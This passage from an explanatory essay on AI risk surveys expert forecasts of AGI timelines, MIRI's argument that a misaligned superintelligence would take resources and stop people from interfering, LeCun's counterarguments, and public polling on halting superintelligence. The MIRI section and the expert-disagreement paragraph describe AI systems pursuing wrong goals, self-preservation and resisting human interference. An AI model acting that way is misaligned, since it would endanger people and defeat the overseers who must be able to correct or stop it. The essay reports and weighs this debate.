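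Other experts disagree with her and with one another. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, Ray Schroeder predicts that AI will make people less selfish by reminding them how their actions affect others. Jonathan Grudin thinks people may eventually deal with one another as impersonally as ants do. Both are thoughtful guesses without much evidence behind them.

### When might it happen?

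Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg sets a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", which is an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. Legg puts the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to a November 2026 report on Digg. Both men work for a company that sells AI, but Legg has predicted dates around 2028 since about 2011, long before there was a product to advertise.

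The median answer among the safety leaders surveyed in February was that AGI had an even chance of existing by 2033. AGI here meant machines able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, so physical jobs counted.

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected a longer wait, and how much longer depended on the wording of the question. They gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same odds for every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the 69-year gap. Perhaps people picture a small chore when they read "task" and their own career when they read "occupation".

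The median respondent in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would become superintelligent, meaning vastly better than people at all professions, within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Respondents gave roughly even odds that Good's argument about an intelligence explosion is broadly correct.

Experts have a poor record with such dates. Minsky's 1970 prediction was far too early, while recent forecasts have often been too late. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, and another quarter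 gave it only 30%. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. This early success is a reason to take Hassabis's and Legg's dates more seriously than the 2023 medians, though it does not prove that 30% was wrong, because things with a 30% chance do happen.

### Why MIRI expects extinction and LeCun does not

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is among the most worried groups. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) concludes that human extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The argument has four main claims:

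1. AI will not stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to playing better than any human in three days.
2. A superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, since it could hardly carry out long and difficult projects otherwise.
3. Its goals would very probably be the wrong ones, because training shapes how a machine behaves without letting anyone choose or check what it wants.
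4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because it would have uses for the resources people live on and reasons to stop people from interfering.

MIRI adds that governments could still prevent the catastrophe with a sufficiently aggressive response.

Small disagreements about the steps produce large disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four claims a 90% chance of being true if the earlier ones are true arrives at a 66% chance of catastrophe (0.9⁴), while someone who gives each a 50% chance arrives at about 6%. MIRI's conclusion also assumes that somebody builds the machine. A person who thought extinction 80% likely in that case, but saw only a 25% chance that anyone would build it that way, would answer 20% in a survey.

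Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that warnings about AI threatening humanity were "complete B.S." Like MIRI, he expects machines to surpass people eventually. But he has long argued that language models will not get there, because they learn from text and understand little of the physical world. He also thinks intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and points to orangutans, which are very clever but mostly solitary and show no interest in ruling one another. He expects engineers to give machines safe objectives and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines.

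His doubts about language models are harder to defend now that these models prove famous theorems and do much of the work at AI laboratories, though proving theorems doesn't show that they can handle physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. The point about orangutans is a good reply to people who imagine a power-hungry robot, but a weaker one to MIRI, whose argument needs only a machine with a goal and a use for more resources. Such a machine could harm people without seeking to dominate them, much as a builder who drains a pond harms the frogs in it.

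The comparison with jet engines is the most important part of the dispute. Engineers made jets safe by studying failures, which they could do because a crash left other engineers alive and in charge. People can learn from AI failures in the same way if the early ones are small, as LeCun expects, but not if the first serious one cannot be undone. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's AI incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Both sides can accept that finding, so it does not settle the dispute.

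Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least worried experts knew least about standard ideas in AI safety, such as the expectation that machines will try to preserve themselves. They might worry more if they read more, or they might know little because they looked at the subject briefly, found it unconvincing and went back to their own work. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain LeCun's doubts, since he has heard the arguments many times.

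### What people want

People can want to prevent a disaster even if they think it is unlikely, so surveys about their preferences don't measure how likely they think it is.

On 22 October 2025, scientists and public figures called for a halt to the development of superintelligence, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It has gathered 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through another organisation's petition. Signatories include Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak, who ten years earlier had looked forward to being a robot's pet. Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the statement is not a ban in the usual sense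 but a demand for adequate safety measures. The signatures show that many people with very different politics want to slow down, but not how many people disagree, since the page offers no way to sign against the statement.

For that we need a poll, and the institute published one at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives the views of 2,000 American adults:

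- 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.
- 73% wanted slow development under heavy regulation, and 12% opposed strong regulation.
- 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

The institute campaigns for the policy that the poll supports, and it gave people short descriptions of the technology before asking their opinions, so the exact figures call for some caution. Its president, Max Tegmark, summed up the result by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That is accurate, but the 95% includes the roughly 31% of respondents who chose neither a race nor a halt. Even so, the gap between 64% and 5% is probably too wide for wording alone to explain.

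Many Americans do not expect AI to be developed the way they want. About half of those polled thought companies would develop advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards, and 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. People who want a superintelligent machine to be safe may also disagree about what that means. One person might call it safe if it never hurt anybody, while a climber might first want to know whether it would close mountains to climbers.
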